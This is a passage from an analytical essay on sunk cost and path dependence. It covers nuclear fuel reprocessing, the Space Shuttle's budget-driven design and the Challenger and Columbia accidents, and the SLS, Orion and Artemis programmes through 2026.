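A simpler explanation is that the waste is still there. Each government inherits more used fuel than the last and has nowhere to put it. Its officials can leave the fuel where it is, bury it elsewhere or reprocess it, and they would consider these options even if nothing remained of the earlier projects. The 2026 campuses fit this explanation, since they combine reprocessing with disposal. Oklahoma, one of the three leading candidates, has never had a nuclear power station. Jeff Starling, its former energy secretary, told StateImpact Oklahoma that nuclear power has no future unless somebody deals with the used fuel (*Hurdles remain in Oklahoma’s path to nuclear lifecycle campus*, 2026).

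Waste alone cannot explain the timing, however, because the stockpile has grown steadily while interest in reprocessing has come and gone. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace links the latest interest to energy security, climate change and the possibility of higher uranium prices. Party politics may also matter, since Republican presidents began all three revivals and a Democrat ended the Bush programme. But Ford, a Republican, began the moratorium, and another Republican blocked the Shoreham shipment.

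The two explanations also overlap, because Ridzuan Chun counts the unsolved waste problem among the reasons that reprocessing returns. They differ over whether the surviving laboratories, companies and rules also make a revival more likely. These probably do, since the idea has outlasted repeated commercial failure and advice against it, but the American record alone isn't enough to tell how much.

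Other countries could provide a better test. Germany, for example, gave up reprocessing but still has used fuel to deal with. If countries that dismantled their reprocessing programmes return to the idea about as often as the United States does, the waste is probably enough to explain the American revivals. If they rarely do, the surviving institutions look more important. The comparison would have to allow for countries that have given up nuclear power, since they have no use for recycled fuel.

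Drafts of the Bush plan and the 2025 order could also show whether officials began with the waste and compared the cost of several solutions, or whether laboratories and companies brought them a reprocessing plan and looked for a current problem to justify it. The opening of a permanent waste store would be the most direct test. If the waste explanation is right, interest in reprocessing should fade once the fuel has somewhere to go. If campaigns for new plants continued with another justification while uranium was still cheap, Ridzuan Chun's argument would be much stronger.

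## The Space Shuttle and the safety decisions that followed from its budget

NASA, the American space agency, flew the reusable Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011. The Shuttle was in service long enough for its sponsors' early promises to affect many later decisions. All seven people on board died on Challenger's last flight in 1986 and on Columbia's in 2003.

A winged orbiter carried the crew and cargo. It rode on the side of a large external tank, which held liquid fuel for the orbiter's engines. Two solid-fuel boosters, one on each side of the tank, provided most of the thrust at launch. NASA recovered the orbiter and boosters after each flight and threw the tank away. The agency had wanted a fully reusable vehicle but could not get the money to develop one.

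### The shuttle NASA could afford

In 1969, the year of the first Moon landing, NASA's head, Thomas Paine, wanted large space stations and an expedition to Mars, with a shuttle to carry people and supplies into orbit. President Nixon's budget director cut a billion dollars from Paine's request. *The Space Shuttle Decision* (Heppenheimer, 1999) recounts how Congress came close to stopping the station and shuttle in 1970, and how NASA shelved the station to save the shuttle.

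With no space station for the shuttle to supply, NASA needed another justification for it and argued that it would save money. If one reusable vehicle launched every American satellite, the cost of each launch should fall sharply. This argument depended on including military satellites, so NASA offered to meet the Air Force's requirements and pay for the vehicle.

The Air Force wanted a cargo bay 60 feet long and a payload of 40,000 pounds. It also wanted the orbiter to take off from the west coast, circle the Earth once over the poles and land at its launch site. Because the Earth turns during that orbit, the orbiter would have to manoeuvre 1,100 miles to the east on its way down. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), this manoeuvre required large triangular wings and a stronger heat shield.

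NASA's preferred design had two piloted stages, an orbiter and a winged booster that would lift it, separate and fly back to a runway. Developing both would cost about $9.9 billion, but in May 1971 the White House Office of Management and Budget told NASA to expect no more than $5 billion over five years. NASA gave up the two-stage design and spent six months looking for a cheaper one.

Budget officials pressed for a smaller orbiter as well. By the end of 1971, NASA estimated that the smallest version would cost $4.7 billion to develop and $6.6 million a flight, compared with $5.5 billion and $7.7 million for the largest. But the largest could carry more than twice as much, so each pound would cost $118 to launch instead of $220. On 3 January 1972 George Shultz, the director of the budget office, chose the largest, and Nixon announced the programme two days later.

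Sunk cost explains this decision poorly, because NASA had paid for little more than studies. Nixon was thinking about jobs in states that mattered in that year's election. He also told James Fletcher, who had replaced Paine, that the country would have to build the Shuttle even if it was a bad investment, because space flight was here to stay.

### A case that needed hundreds of flights

NASA had paid the firm Mathematica to study whether the vehicle was worth building. The first study, in May 1971, assumed 736 flights between 1978 and 1990, or about 57 a year. These were the estimated costs of launching the same payloads in two different ways, in billions of dollars (rounded):

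| | Existing rockets | Fully reusable shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Development, facilities and fleet | 1.5 | 12.8 |
| Launches | 13.1 | 5.5 |
| Satellites and other payloads | 43.6 | 25.9 |
| Total | 58.3 | 44.2 |

Even with 736 flights, transport by shuttle would cost $18.3 billion, compared with $14.7 billion for existing rockets. The shuttle's whole advantage came from cheaper satellites. Engineers could in theory use simpler, heavier parts if astronauts could repair a satellite in orbit or bring it home, but manufacturers had spent years learning to build satellites that didn't need repair. NASA's Joseph McGolrick described an old satellite as "effectively, garbage" and found that users had no interest in getting one back.

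William Niskanen, an economist at the budget office, said NASA's flight forecasts "start at a number that strains credibility and go up from there". The forecasts relied on lists of missions that NASA and the Air Force hoped to fly up to twenty years later, most of which nobody had agreed to fund.

In January 1972, Heiss and Morgenstern applied the method to the cheaper design in *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System*. They assumed either 514 or 624 flights between 1979 and 1990 and concluded that the Shuttle would break even at about 25 to 30 flights a year. They also wrote that the government should build a reusable system only if somebody could show conclusively what it was for. The economic case failed without a high flight rate, so the study gave NASA a strong reason to defend one.

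### Solid boosters and no way out

In early 1972 NASA still had to choose the boosters. Heppenheimer reproduces an internal budget office memo that compared the options:

| Booster | Cost to develop the whole Shuttle | Cost per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid fuel, fed by pressure | $6.21 billion | $9.3 million |
| Liquid fuel, fed by pumps | $5.88 billion | $8.6 million |
| Solid fuel | $5.15 billion | $10.4 million |

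Only the solid boosters came within the budget office's new limit of $5.5 billion. Compared with the pump-fed design, they saved $730 million in development but added $1.8 million to the cost of each flight. The saving would therefore run out after about 406 flights, and NASA was forecasting more than 500.

There was still a reasonable case on cost for choosing solid boosters. At the budget office's discount rate of 10 per cent, the pump-fed design's savings over 514 flights would have been worth only a little more than $500 million when flights began. The Shuttle flew only 135 times, which made the case for solid boosters stronger.

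The Shuttle's solid boosters could not be shut down after ignition, and the orbiter had no safe way to separate during the roughly two minutes they burned. The 1972 estimates included $260 million for rockets that might help in an emergency, but a budget official thought the case for them was weak, and NASA soon dropped them. The agency accepted a design without a crew escape system because it believed the Shuttle would be far safer than earlier spacecraft. The first four flights, each with two people on board, had ejection seats, but later crews had nothing comparable during ascent.

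McDonnell Douglas, one of the companies competing for the booster work, had warned NASA that hot gas could burn through a joint between two segments of a booster. If this happened next to the tank or the orbiter, there might be no time to detect it and escape. The company had reviewed 2,128 firings of solid rocket motors and found 13 relevant failures. It suggested thicker insulation and a second rubber sealing ring in each joint.

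Thirteen failures in 2,128 firings is about 0.6 per cent. At that rate, a vehicle with two boosters would have a booster failure about once every 80 flights. This estimate is rough because the motors were of several types and engineers had found ways to prevent many of the faults from recurring. But it was hard to reconcile with a plan to fly 50 times a year with no means of escape for the crew.

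### Forecast and record

The Shuttle first flew in April 1981, three years late. NASA came close to its development budget, exceeding it by about 15 per cent after inflation, but its forecasts for operating the vehicle were much less accurate:

| | Forecast | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Flights from 1979 to 1990 | 514 or 624 | 38 |
| Most flights in a year | About 50 | 9 |
| Cost per flight in 1971 dollars | $7.7 million | About $53 million in 1985 |
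| Time to prepare an orbiter for its next flight | 10 working days | Average of 67 days by the end of 1985 |
| Flights per orbiter | 100 | 39 at most |

The low flight rate helps explain the high cost per flight, because NASA had to pay for much of its workforce and equipment however often it flew. If the entire cost of the nine flights in 1985 had been fixed, spreading it over 50 flights would have reduced the cost per flight to about $9.5 million in 1971 dollars. The actual cost per flight would have been higher, because extra flights would have added to the total.

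NASA had a financial reason to fly more often and attract as many customers as possible. It charged commercial customers $42 million a launch, less than a third of the real cost. In July 1982, after only four flights, President Reagan declared the Shuttle "fully operational". According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA wanted that status partly to win approval for a space station and partly to compete with Europe's Ariane rocket.

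Other parts of the government had also come to depend on the Shuttle. In 1979, when it was late and thought to be a billion dollars over budget, President Carter ordered a review of whether to continue. A key reason for keeping it was that the United States needed it to launch the satellites that would check Soviet compliance with an arms treaty. This was lock-in rather than the sunk-cost effect, because earlier decisions had left the government short of other ways to launch those satellites, and cancelling the Shuttle would have weakened its future ability to monitor the treaty.

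### Challenger

On 27 January 1986 NASA called off an attempt to launch Challenger. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, later described what followed to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission). Freezing weather was forecast for the next morning, and in a teleconference that evening engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch.

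Thiokol's engineers were worried about the joints between the booster segments. Each joint had two rubber sealing rings, called O-rings, to hold back the hot gas. The joint opened slightly when the booster ignited, and the rings had to spring outwards to fill the gap, which they did more slowly when cold. Gas had already damaged rings on several flights, and the worst leak had occurred on the coldest launch, with the joint at about 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius). The company advised in writing against launching below that temperature.

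NASA's booster managers challenged the advice. The engineers had few data, and gas had also leaked on a warm day. Thiokol's managers asked for time to talk privately, then overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Some engineers still objected. The senior NASA officials who gave final permission did not know about the dispute, and the Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, when a joint in the right-hand booster failed.

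Because of poor communication, nobody at the top knew of the objection in time to stop the launch, but the managers who had heard it went ahead anyway. The Rogers Commission traced their decision to the joint's history. Managers at NASA and Thiokol "first failed to recognize it as a problem, then failed to fix it", and eventually treated it as an acceptable risk.

The planned flight rate had made it difficult to stop flying and fix the joint. NASA was trying to reach 24 flights a year by 1989 and had orders for 44 more commercial launches. Grounding the fleet in 1985 to redesign the joint would have delayed all its customers and undermined the claim that the Shuttle was operational. The engineers faced the same difficulty on a smaller scale the night before the launch, because they had to prove that launching was unsafe, when normally their managers would have had to show that it was safe.

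After the accident, NASA redesigned the joint and did not fly the Shuttle again for 32 months. Reagan ended commercial satellite launches on the Shuttle, and the Defense Department moved nearly all its future satellites to other rockets. These decisions made the country less dependent on one vehicle but removed much of the traffic assumed in the original economic case.

### Normalisation of deviance

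The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA had come to accept damage to the O-rings. She called the process "normalisation of deviance", in which people gradually accept a departure from safety norms because nothing has yet gone wrong. According to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she also used the term "structural secrecy" for the way layers of administration kept important information from the people who needed it.

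The joints in the Shuttle's solid rocket boosters were supposed to keep all hot gas away from the O-rings. When engineers first found damage, they analysed it, judged that the rings had enough margin and approved the next flight. That flight returned safely, which seemed to confirm their judgement. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original requirement, so they could keep approving flights without hiding evidence or breaking a rule.

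Each safe return was only weak evidence that the joint worked. If the chance of losing the Shuttle had been 1 in 25 on every flight, NASA would have had about a 38 per cent chance of completing its first 24 flights safely. The damaged rings were more informative because they showed that the joint was not working as designed.

Normalisation of deviance can look like the sunk-cost effect because people carry on after bad news in both cases. Managers influenced by sunk costs carry on because they don't want to waste what the organisation has already spent, while managers who have normalised a fault do so because it no longer seems dangerous. NASA's engineers could still have grown used to damaged O-rings if the agency had been given the Shuttle for free. Normalisation leads people to underestimate the future cost of continuing when they decide whether to stop.

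*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies Vaughan's idea to AI companies and contrasts it with the view that managers knowingly trade safety for other gains. On that view, the remedy is to punish bad decisions. Punishment is less useful against normalisation, because the managers sincerely think their decisions are safe. A new manager may help against escalation, but may not help against normalisation if they inherit paperwork that already classes the fault as acceptable. Someone needs to compare the vehicle with its original requirements, much as American defence law makes the Pentagon keep a weapon's original cost estimate.

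### Columbia and the station deadline

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external tank and hit the orbiter's left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day and asked for military images of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. The engineers analysed the damage with a computer model designed for much smaller debris and concluded that it would not endanger the flight. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through a hole in its front edge and the orbiter broke up over Texas.

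NASA originally required that no debris hit the orbiter, but foam came off the tank on most flights and staff repaired the dents afterwards. In October 2002 foam from the same part of the tank had struck a booster. Managers ordered an investigation but let the next two missions, including Columbia's, go ahead before it was finished. Like the damaged O-rings, foam strikes had become familiar because earlier crews had survived them.

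NASA was also under pressure to finish the American core of the International Space Station. The Shuttle was due to deliver the last part, a connecting module called Node 2, on 19 February 2004. After large overruns, the White House and Congress had put NASA "on probation" and would not consider a larger station unless NASA kept to its cost and schedule. In a passage quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2003), the investigators found that managers dismissed any suggestion that the date would be hard to meet.

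NASA distributed a screen saver that counted down to the launch. Steven Wallace, a member of the investigation board, told reporters there was a line between building morale and adding subtle pressure, according to SpaceRef.

Admiral Harold Gehman, who led the Columbia accident investigation, said that every manager denied there was any schedule pressure, while the workers all reported a lot of it (Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*).

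The deadline's effect on what managers did during the flight is harder to show. They had a motive to treat the foam as harmless, because a serious finding could have grounded the fleet and made the February date impossible. But NASA had accepted foam strikes long before it set that date. The deadline probably mattered more in October 2002, when managers had to decide whether to keep flying while they investigated.

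Better images might have allowed a rescue. After the accident, NASA engineers concluded that another orbiter, Atlantis, could possibly have reached the crew in time if managers had recognised the danger early in the flight. The rescue would have been risky, and it relied on the chance that Atlantis was nearly ready to launch.

### Would more money have prevented the accidents?

One view is that both accidents were management failures that could have happened to a better-funded vehicle. Apollo was far better funded, yet three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test in 1967. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that rockets of every design fail on 2 to 5 per cent of launches, while the Shuttle's two losses in 135 flights are a rate of about 1.5 per cent. NASA's preferred two-stage design would have had its own dangers, including a second piloted vehicle and 12 main engines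 on the booster.

The history of the joint also supports this view, since the Shuttle flew 110 more times after the redesign without losing a booster. Choosing solid boosters had not made the Challenger accident inevitable, and NASA could have fixed the joint earlier without replacing the whole design.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced the causes of the accident to the "original compromises that were required to gain approval for the shuttle", as quoted in *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. It also blamed later shortages of money, schedule pressure and the habit of treating an experimental vehicle as an operational one. The Board thought NASA had agreed to run a risky vehicle as safely as possible, but it was not convinced that the agency had done so or that Congress and the White House had provided enough money.

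The budget most clearly affected how well the crew was protected when something failed. A crew in a capsule on top of a rocket sits above most falling debris and can have an escape rocket to pull it clear. The Shuttle's crew had neither protection, but a larger budget might not have provided them, since NASA's fully reusable design also placed a winged orbiter on the booster's back.

The link between the budget and schedule pressure is stronger. NASA won approval by promising frequent, cheap flights, then had to pursue a flight rate the vehicle could not reach. More development money alone would not have removed that pressure. NASA would also have needed a realistic forecast of fewer flights, and the Shuttle would then have failed the economic test its supporters used to justify it.

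### Retirement

In January 2004 President George W. Bush announced that NASA would finish the space station and retire the Shuttle by 2010. The plan included a new spacecraft and a return to the Moon, which gave NASA and its contractors other work. Most satellite launches had already moved to other rockets after Challenger, and Russia's Soyuz spacecraft could carry crews to the station.

The International Space Station was the main reason not to retire the Shuttle immediately. Europe and Japan had built laboratories to fit the Shuttle's cargo bay, and no other vehicle was ready to deliver them. Immediate retirement would have broken promises to those partners and left the station incomplete. Each assembly flight left less of the station to build, so the Shuttle became easier to retire.

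Waiting exposed crews to more risk. NASA flew 22 more missions after Columbia. At the previous loss rate of two in 113 flights, the chance of losing another orbiter during those missions was about one in three. Improvements to the tank and inspections in orbit should have lowered that risk, but nobody could know by how much.

The new plan also gave NASA another deadline. *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says* describes how the agency, trying to finish the station by 2010, delivered a modified fuel tank to the launch site before completing the tests meant to show it was safe. Foam had nearly hit Discovery's wing on the previous flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had warned that NASA would become less vigilant as memories of the accident faded.

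The last Shuttle landed in July 2011. Its replacement was not ready, so American astronauts travelled to the International Space Station on Russian spacecraft for almost nine years. NASA kept Shuttle engines and booster parts for its next large rocket.

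## Constellation, the Space Launch System and Artemis

The Space Launch System (SLS) is a rocket that reuses the Shuttle's engines and boosters. It first flew in 2022 and launches Orion, a capsule built to carry astronauts to the Moon. Congress ordered the rocket in 2010, eight months after President Obama announced the end of Constellation, an earlier Moon programme. The law required NASA to build it, as far as practicable, with contracts, workers and parts from the programmes that were ending.

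### Constellation

Constellation grew out of President George W. Bush's 2004 plan to retire the Shuttle and return to the Moon. The Ares I rocket, whose first stage was a longer version of the Shuttle's solid booster, would launch astronauts in the Orion capsule. The much larger Ares V would launch a lunar lander called Altair, and the two spacecraft would meet in orbit.

In 2009 the White House asked ten experts, led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, to review the plan. *Seeking a Human Spaceflight Program Worthy of a Great Nation*, the report of the Review of U.S. Human Spaceflight Plans Committee, describes a programme that never received the money its designers had assumed. In 2005 the designers had counted on about $10 billion a year for exploration in the long run, but by 2009 the government was planning on about $7 billion. MIT Technology Review (2009) put the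 shortfall up to 2020 at $28 billion.

The plan also depended on retiring the International Space Station in early 2016 to free money for the Moon, although Ares I was first meant to carry crews to that station. NASA had hoped to start those flights in 2012 and now expected 2015. The committee's analysts thought 2017 more likely and 2019 possible. On that estimate, Ares I would have been ready only after the station had been retired. Keeping the station longer would have left even less money for the rocket.

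The Augustine committee thought that engineers could solve Constellation's technical problems, but it objected to the budget, under which astronauts would not reach the Moon until well into the 2030s, if ever. It found that any worthwhile exploration programme would need about $3 billion more a year. It offered options instead of a recommendation, and advised that any change should be based on "future costs and future benefits" and made only for compelling reasons. This advice is close to the rule for continuing or stopping, with an allowance for the cost of changing direction.

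One of its comparisons shows how existing facilities can favour an existing plan. A commercial rocket, the Delta IV Heavy, could have launched Orion. But if NASA was going to build its own heavy rocket later, it would have had to maintain its factories and launch sites in the meantime, and that cost would have cancelled any saving from using the Delta. The Delta made sense only if NASA gave up building heavy rockets altogether.

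By 2009 NASA had obligated more than $10 billion in contracts, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. Obligated money is legally committed but not necessarily paid out. NASA expected Constellation to cost more than $97 billion by 2020. Spending on Ares and Orion came to over $9 billion, according to testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee.

### A cancellation that took fourteen months

Obama proposed ending Constellation in February 2010. He wanted to pay companies to carry crews to the space station and to develop new technology before choosing another large rocket. Jim Kohlenberger, a White House science official, said that having put $9 billion into a programme that could not work "really isn't an excuse to pour another $50 billion into it", SpaceNews reported. Charles Bolden, the head of NASA, told his staff that Congress was unlikely to reverse the decision.

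The fiercest critics came from Alabama, Florida, Louisiana, Texas and Utah, which all had a large stake in Constellation. The NASA centre in Alabama managed Ares, and ATK, a company in Utah, was the main contractor for the first stage of Ares I. Bart Gordon, the Tennessee Democrat who chaired the House science committee, also objected, though he had no such local interest. Senator Bill Nelson of Florida pointed out that NASA would have no fallback if the commercial vehicles failed.

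Staff of the House Science Committee (2010) calculated that Obama's plan budgeted $47 billion less up to 2025 than the Augustine committee had considered necessary. Constellation's supporters could therefore argue, without appealing to past spending, that the White House was replacing one underfunded programme with another.

An existing spending law barred NASA from ending any part of Constellation until Congress agreed, and a series of temporary budgets left the ban in place. Congress did not lift it until 15 April 2011, according to the *Constellation Fact Sheet* (2011).

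In 2010, NASA and its contractors disagreed about who should set money aside for the cost of closing contracts. ATK said its contract had never included those costs. SpaceNews reported that a NASA official had written in 2007 that the agency would find the money if a termination became necessary.

### What the 2010 Act preserved

In October 2010 Obama signed the *National Aeronautics and Space Administration Authorization Act of 2010*, a compromise that accepted commercial crews for the space station but also kept Orion and ordered a government rocket. These sections did most to tie the new rocket to the old programmes:

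| Section | What NASA had to do |
|---|---|
| 302(b) | Extend or modify existing contracts where practicable, partly to limit the cost of terminating them |
| 302(c) | Build a rocket that could lift 70 to 100 tons at first and at least 130 tons with an added upper stage, and keep skills in solid motors, liquid engines and large fuel tanks |
| 303(a) | Continue developing a crew capsule, building on the Orion project |
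| 304(a) | Use contracts, investments, workers and suppliers from the Shuttle, Orion and Ares I where practicable, including solid rocket motors |
| 602(b) | Use the Shuttle's workforce, assets and infrastructure for the new rocket "to the maximum extent practicable" |

The Act didn't name a supplier, and the word "practicable" left NASA some discretion. But a company with an existing contract for solid boosters had an advantage. Section 309 also required NASA to report how it would use the existing contracts and workers, and to justify any departure from the capabilities that Congress had set. By contrast, under American defence law, a weapons programme with a critical cost overrun ends unless the defence secretary justifies keeping it.

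Congress was open about the industrial interests involved in the 2010 Act. Section 2 calls it essential to the country's economic well-being to keep the aerospace industry and its skilled workers engaged in demanding projects. Section 306 ordered a study of how retiring the Shuttle would affect the makers of rocket motors. These are reasons to protect what the earlier spending had created, and they would apply even if the $9 billion already spent were ignored. The Act is therefore a better example of path dependence than of the sunk-cost effect.

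Congress gave priority to the rocket and capsule, authorising $10.8 billion for them over three years, compared with $1.3 billion for commercial crew vehicles.

The rocket's purpose was less clear. The Act mentions the Moon, asteroids and eventually Mars, but sets no date for reaching any of them. An audit quoted in NASA Watch's *Inspector General Flunks NASA Management On Artemis/SLS/Orion* found that, without defined missions, NASA had promised Congress only the cost and date of demonstrating each system's initial capability. The Augustine committee had advised choosing goals before vehicles. Congress instead ordered the vehicles in 2010, and NASA had no firm programme of Moon landings until Artemis in 2019.

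### The cost of a launch

The 2010 Act set a goal of having the main parts of the rocket ready by the end of 2016. The rocket first flew in November 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission. By then it had cost $23.8 billion, according to NASA's independent auditor, the Office of Inspector General (NASA OIG, 2023).

Reusing Shuttle hardware saved less than its supporters had hoped. NASA had engines left over from the Shuttle, but it had to adapt them and lengthen the boosters for the new rocket, and pay to restart engine production. The inspector general found that the booster and engine contracts had together grown by about $6 billion.

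NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of the Artemis Missions* (2021) produced the best-known cost estimate, $4.1 billion per launch for the first four missions. This includes about $2.2 billion for the rocket, $1 billion for the Orion capsule, $300 million for the European module that powers it and almost $600 million for work on the ground. Paul Martin, then the inspector general, told Congress in 2022 that the programme's costs were unsustainable. John Honeycutt, who managed the rocket for NASA, disputed the estimate, which led NASA Watch to ask in *Does Anyone Know What A SLS Launch Actually Costs* (2022) what he thought the true figure was.

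In January 2024 NASA's acting inspector general, George Scott, raised the estimated cost per mission to at least $4.2 billion. This still excluded the $42 billion already spent on developing the rocket, capsule and launch facilities. Dividing that equally among the first four missions would add $10.5 billion to each.

Anyone judging Congress's choice in 2010 should count the $42 billion, because a different choice could have avoided it, but it is a sunk cost for anyone deciding whether to fly a fifth mission. Skipping one launch would save NASA less than the $4.2 billion, because many of the costs in that figure are fixed, as they were for the Shuttle.

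### The 2025 proposal to stop

In May 2025 President Trump's budget proposed retiring the rocket and Orion after the third mission and using commercial vehicles instead. It also proposed cancelling Gateway, a small space station planned for lunar orbit. The budget document put the cost of the rocket alone at $4 billion a launch, although the inspector general's figure also included the capsule and ground systems.

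Flying two more missions before stopping was a reasonable way to apply the rule. Much of the hardware for them already existed, so they would cost less to complete than later flights. The proposal was also easier to accept than immediate cancellation, because it gave contractors and NASA centres several years to find other work.

Congress rejected the proposal within two months. The tax and spending law that Trump signed on 4 July 2025 provided $4.1 billion for the rockets for the fourth and fifth missions and $2.6 billion for Gateway. The rocket funding matches the old estimate for a single launch only by coincidence. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort, argued that the United States had to reach the Moon before China. He also represents Texas, where NASA manages Orion and Gateway. His argument did not depend on the money already spent, though that spending was part of the reason for the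 lack of a ready alternative.

### The Artemis II heat shield

Orion returns from the Moon at about 25,000 miles an hour. Its heat shield is made of Avcoat, a material designed to char and wear away gradually, carrying heat with it. After Artemis I landed in December 2022, engineers found that pieces of charred Avcoat had instead broken off in more than 100 places. The cabin had stayed at a comfortable temperature, so a crew would have survived.

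NASA spent about two years finding out why Orion's heat shield had cracked. The capsule had made a "skip" entry, in which it dips into the atmosphere, rises and descends again. Between the two dips, the outside of the shield charred more slowly, while the hot material underneath kept producing gas. Where the shield's Avcoat material was not porous enough, the trapped gas built up pressure and cracked the char. The cracking had not appeared in ground tests before the flight because they used more intense heating, which allowed the gas to escape. Engineers later reproduced it in a laboratory.

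By then workers had already fitted a similar shield to the capsule for Artemis II, which would carry four astronauts around the Moon. NASA had four main options:

- Fly the same path as Artemis I and accept similar damage. This would cause the least delay but would leave the cause untouched.
- Keep the shield and change the return path, so that Orion spent less time in the conditions that had caused the cracking.
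- Replace the shield with a more porous one, which meant taking the capsule apart and probably waiting another year or more.
- Test the shield on another flight without a crew, using up a rocket and a capsule that NASA had intended for astronauts.

In December 2024 NASA decided to keep the heat shield and change the capsule's re-entry path. It also delayed the flight from September 2025 to April 2026, partly because of unrelated work on the life-support system. An independent team led by Paul Hill, a former Shuttle flight director, had reviewed the investigation and agreed with NASA about the cause.

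The best-known dissenter was Charles Camarda, a specialist in heat protection who had flown on the first Shuttle mission after the Columbia accident. He argued that NASA could not predict how cracks would grow and was repeating the reasoning that had preceded the Shuttle disasters. In January 2026 Jared Isaacman, the new head of NASA, had engineers present their evidence to Camarda and another former astronaut, Danny Olivas. The engineers described tests of the structure beneath the Avcoat, which suggested that the crew would survive even if large pieces of the shield came away. This satisfied Olivas but not Camarda.

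Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and returned safely nine days later. NASA's first inspections reportedly found much less damage to the heat shield than on Artemis I.

As with the early Shuttle flights, a safe return alone is weak evidence of safety. The heat shield's condition is better evidence, because NASA's explanation implied that the new path would cause less cracking. But one flight cannot show how the same shield would behave if its material varied more or the capsule had to return on another path.

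The decision resembled the one to keep flying with damaged O-rings before Challenger, because in both cases managers accepted hardware that had not met its requirements. But this time NASA stopped flying to investigate, identified how the damage happened and changed the conditions that had caused it. The head of the agency also heard the objection before the launch, unlike the senior officials who approved Challenger's last flight.

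NASA decided to make the Avcoat more consistently porous for later missions, but kept the heat shield already on the capsule. The delay and work of removing that shield were legitimate reasons to keep it, provided that NASA was right about the remaining risk, but the money already spent on it was not.

The programme's cost also made it harder to test the new return path without a crew. NASA could have done so with a cheaper rocket that flew several times a year, but an extra test is very hard to justify when each launch costs about $4 billion and the next rocket is years away.

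### What NASA cancelled in 2026

In February 2026 NASA announced that it would stop upgrading the Space Launch System and fly one standard version more often. It added a mission in Earth orbit before the first Artemis Moon landing, which was planned for 2028, and aimed to land a crew every year after that. In March it set aside Gateway in favour of a base on the Moon's surface.

The changes affected four unfinished systems. The Exploration Upper Stage would have made the rocket more powerful, the Universal Stage Adapter would have held extra cargo below Orion, and Mobile Launcher 2 was the tower needed to launch the larger rocket. The fourth, the Habitation and Logistics Outpost, was Gateway's living quarters. NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026) compares the original contracts with the position when NASA stopped work, and projects what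 would have happened if it had continued:

| System | First contract value | Value when work stopped | Projected cost to deliver | Original and projected delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper stage | $962 million | Almost $2 billion | $3.7 billion | 2021; 2028 |
| Stage adapter | $131 million | $353 million | $497 million | 2021; 2030 |
| Mobile launcher | $383 million | Almost $1.6 billion | $2 billion | 2023; 2026 |
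| Living quarters | $1.3 billion | $1.9 billion | No estimate | 2025; 2031 |

The combined value of the contracts had grown from nearly $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion. A contract's value is the agreed price of the work, including fees, and NASA may not yet have paid all of it. By December 2019, NASA had spent about $516 million of the $962 million allocated to the upper stage. Total spending on the four systems could therefore be considerably lower than $5.9 billion, so that figure does not show how much the cancellations wasted. The memo does not give a total for spending.

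RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2026) puts spending on the launcher at $1.4 billion. The inspector general projected that finishing it would cost roughly another $600 million, followed by one or two years of testing. That might look like a good price, and Ars Technica's *13 years and $500 million for a stage adapter* (2026) reports that some contractors complained that NASA was abandoning nearly finished hardware.

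The launcher was of little use without the upper stage, so NASA had to value the launcher, upper stage and adapter together. The inspector general projected that they would cost about $6.2 billion in total, more than $2 billion above their contract values. The larger rocket was also most useful for carrying parts of Gateway alongside Orion. Once NASA preferred a base on the surface, each of these systems lost part of its justification.

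The inspector general's projections are rough. They extrapolate from past growth in the contractors' estimates, and the auditors did not interview NASA officials. In 2024 the office had warned that the launcher could cost $2.5 billion, then reduced its projection to $2 billion after the contractor's performance improved. NASA objected that the projections were based on outdated plans, although it agreed that all four systems had serious problems.

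The memo gives a better account of how the costs grew. NASA signed the contract for the launcher before it had settled the design of the upper stage the launcher was meant to serve. Because the contract reimbursed the builder's costs, NASA had to pay when the work proved harder than expected. NASA also planned to have Gateway's living quarters ready to launch in November 2024, although its own analyses put the chance of meeting that date below 1 per cent. An independent review board warned that the "lack of schedule realism may be driving suboptimal engineering decisions".

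Some of the hardware may have salvage value. RealClearInvestigations reports that NASA will strip the launcher for spare parts. In April, the agency was studying whether the living quarters could be used on the Moon, despite corrosion throughout their main structure. NASA had not made final decisions about reuse as of the June memo.

The new plan has not yet received the same scrutiny. Isaacman has said that NASA will invest about $20 billion in the Moon base over seven years, but the agency has not published a total cost for its wider Moon and Mars programme, according to Columbia Gorge News. There is therefore stronger evidence that the old systems were poor value than that their replacements will be good value.

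### Was continuity worth the price?

Defenders of the 2010 Act say it preserved skills that would have been slow and expensive to rebuild. At a U.S. Senate hearing on the law, one supporter argued that using existing resources and knowledge would help NASA avoid its past financial mistakes. The Augustine committee made a stronger argument about safety. Rockets derived from proven ones had usually been more reliable on their early flights than completely new designs. The Space Launch System's first two flights fit that pattern, although two flights are too few to establish its reliability.

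The case for preserving skills is mixed. Workers who knew how to make solid boosters kept doing so, and the country kept an industry that might otherwise have shrunk. But NASA had not developed a new rocket for more than 20 years, so the Shuttle workforce had more experience operating a vehicle than designing one. Launch crews also got little practice during the more than three years between Artemis I and Artemis II, which is one reason NASA plans to fly a standard rocket more often.

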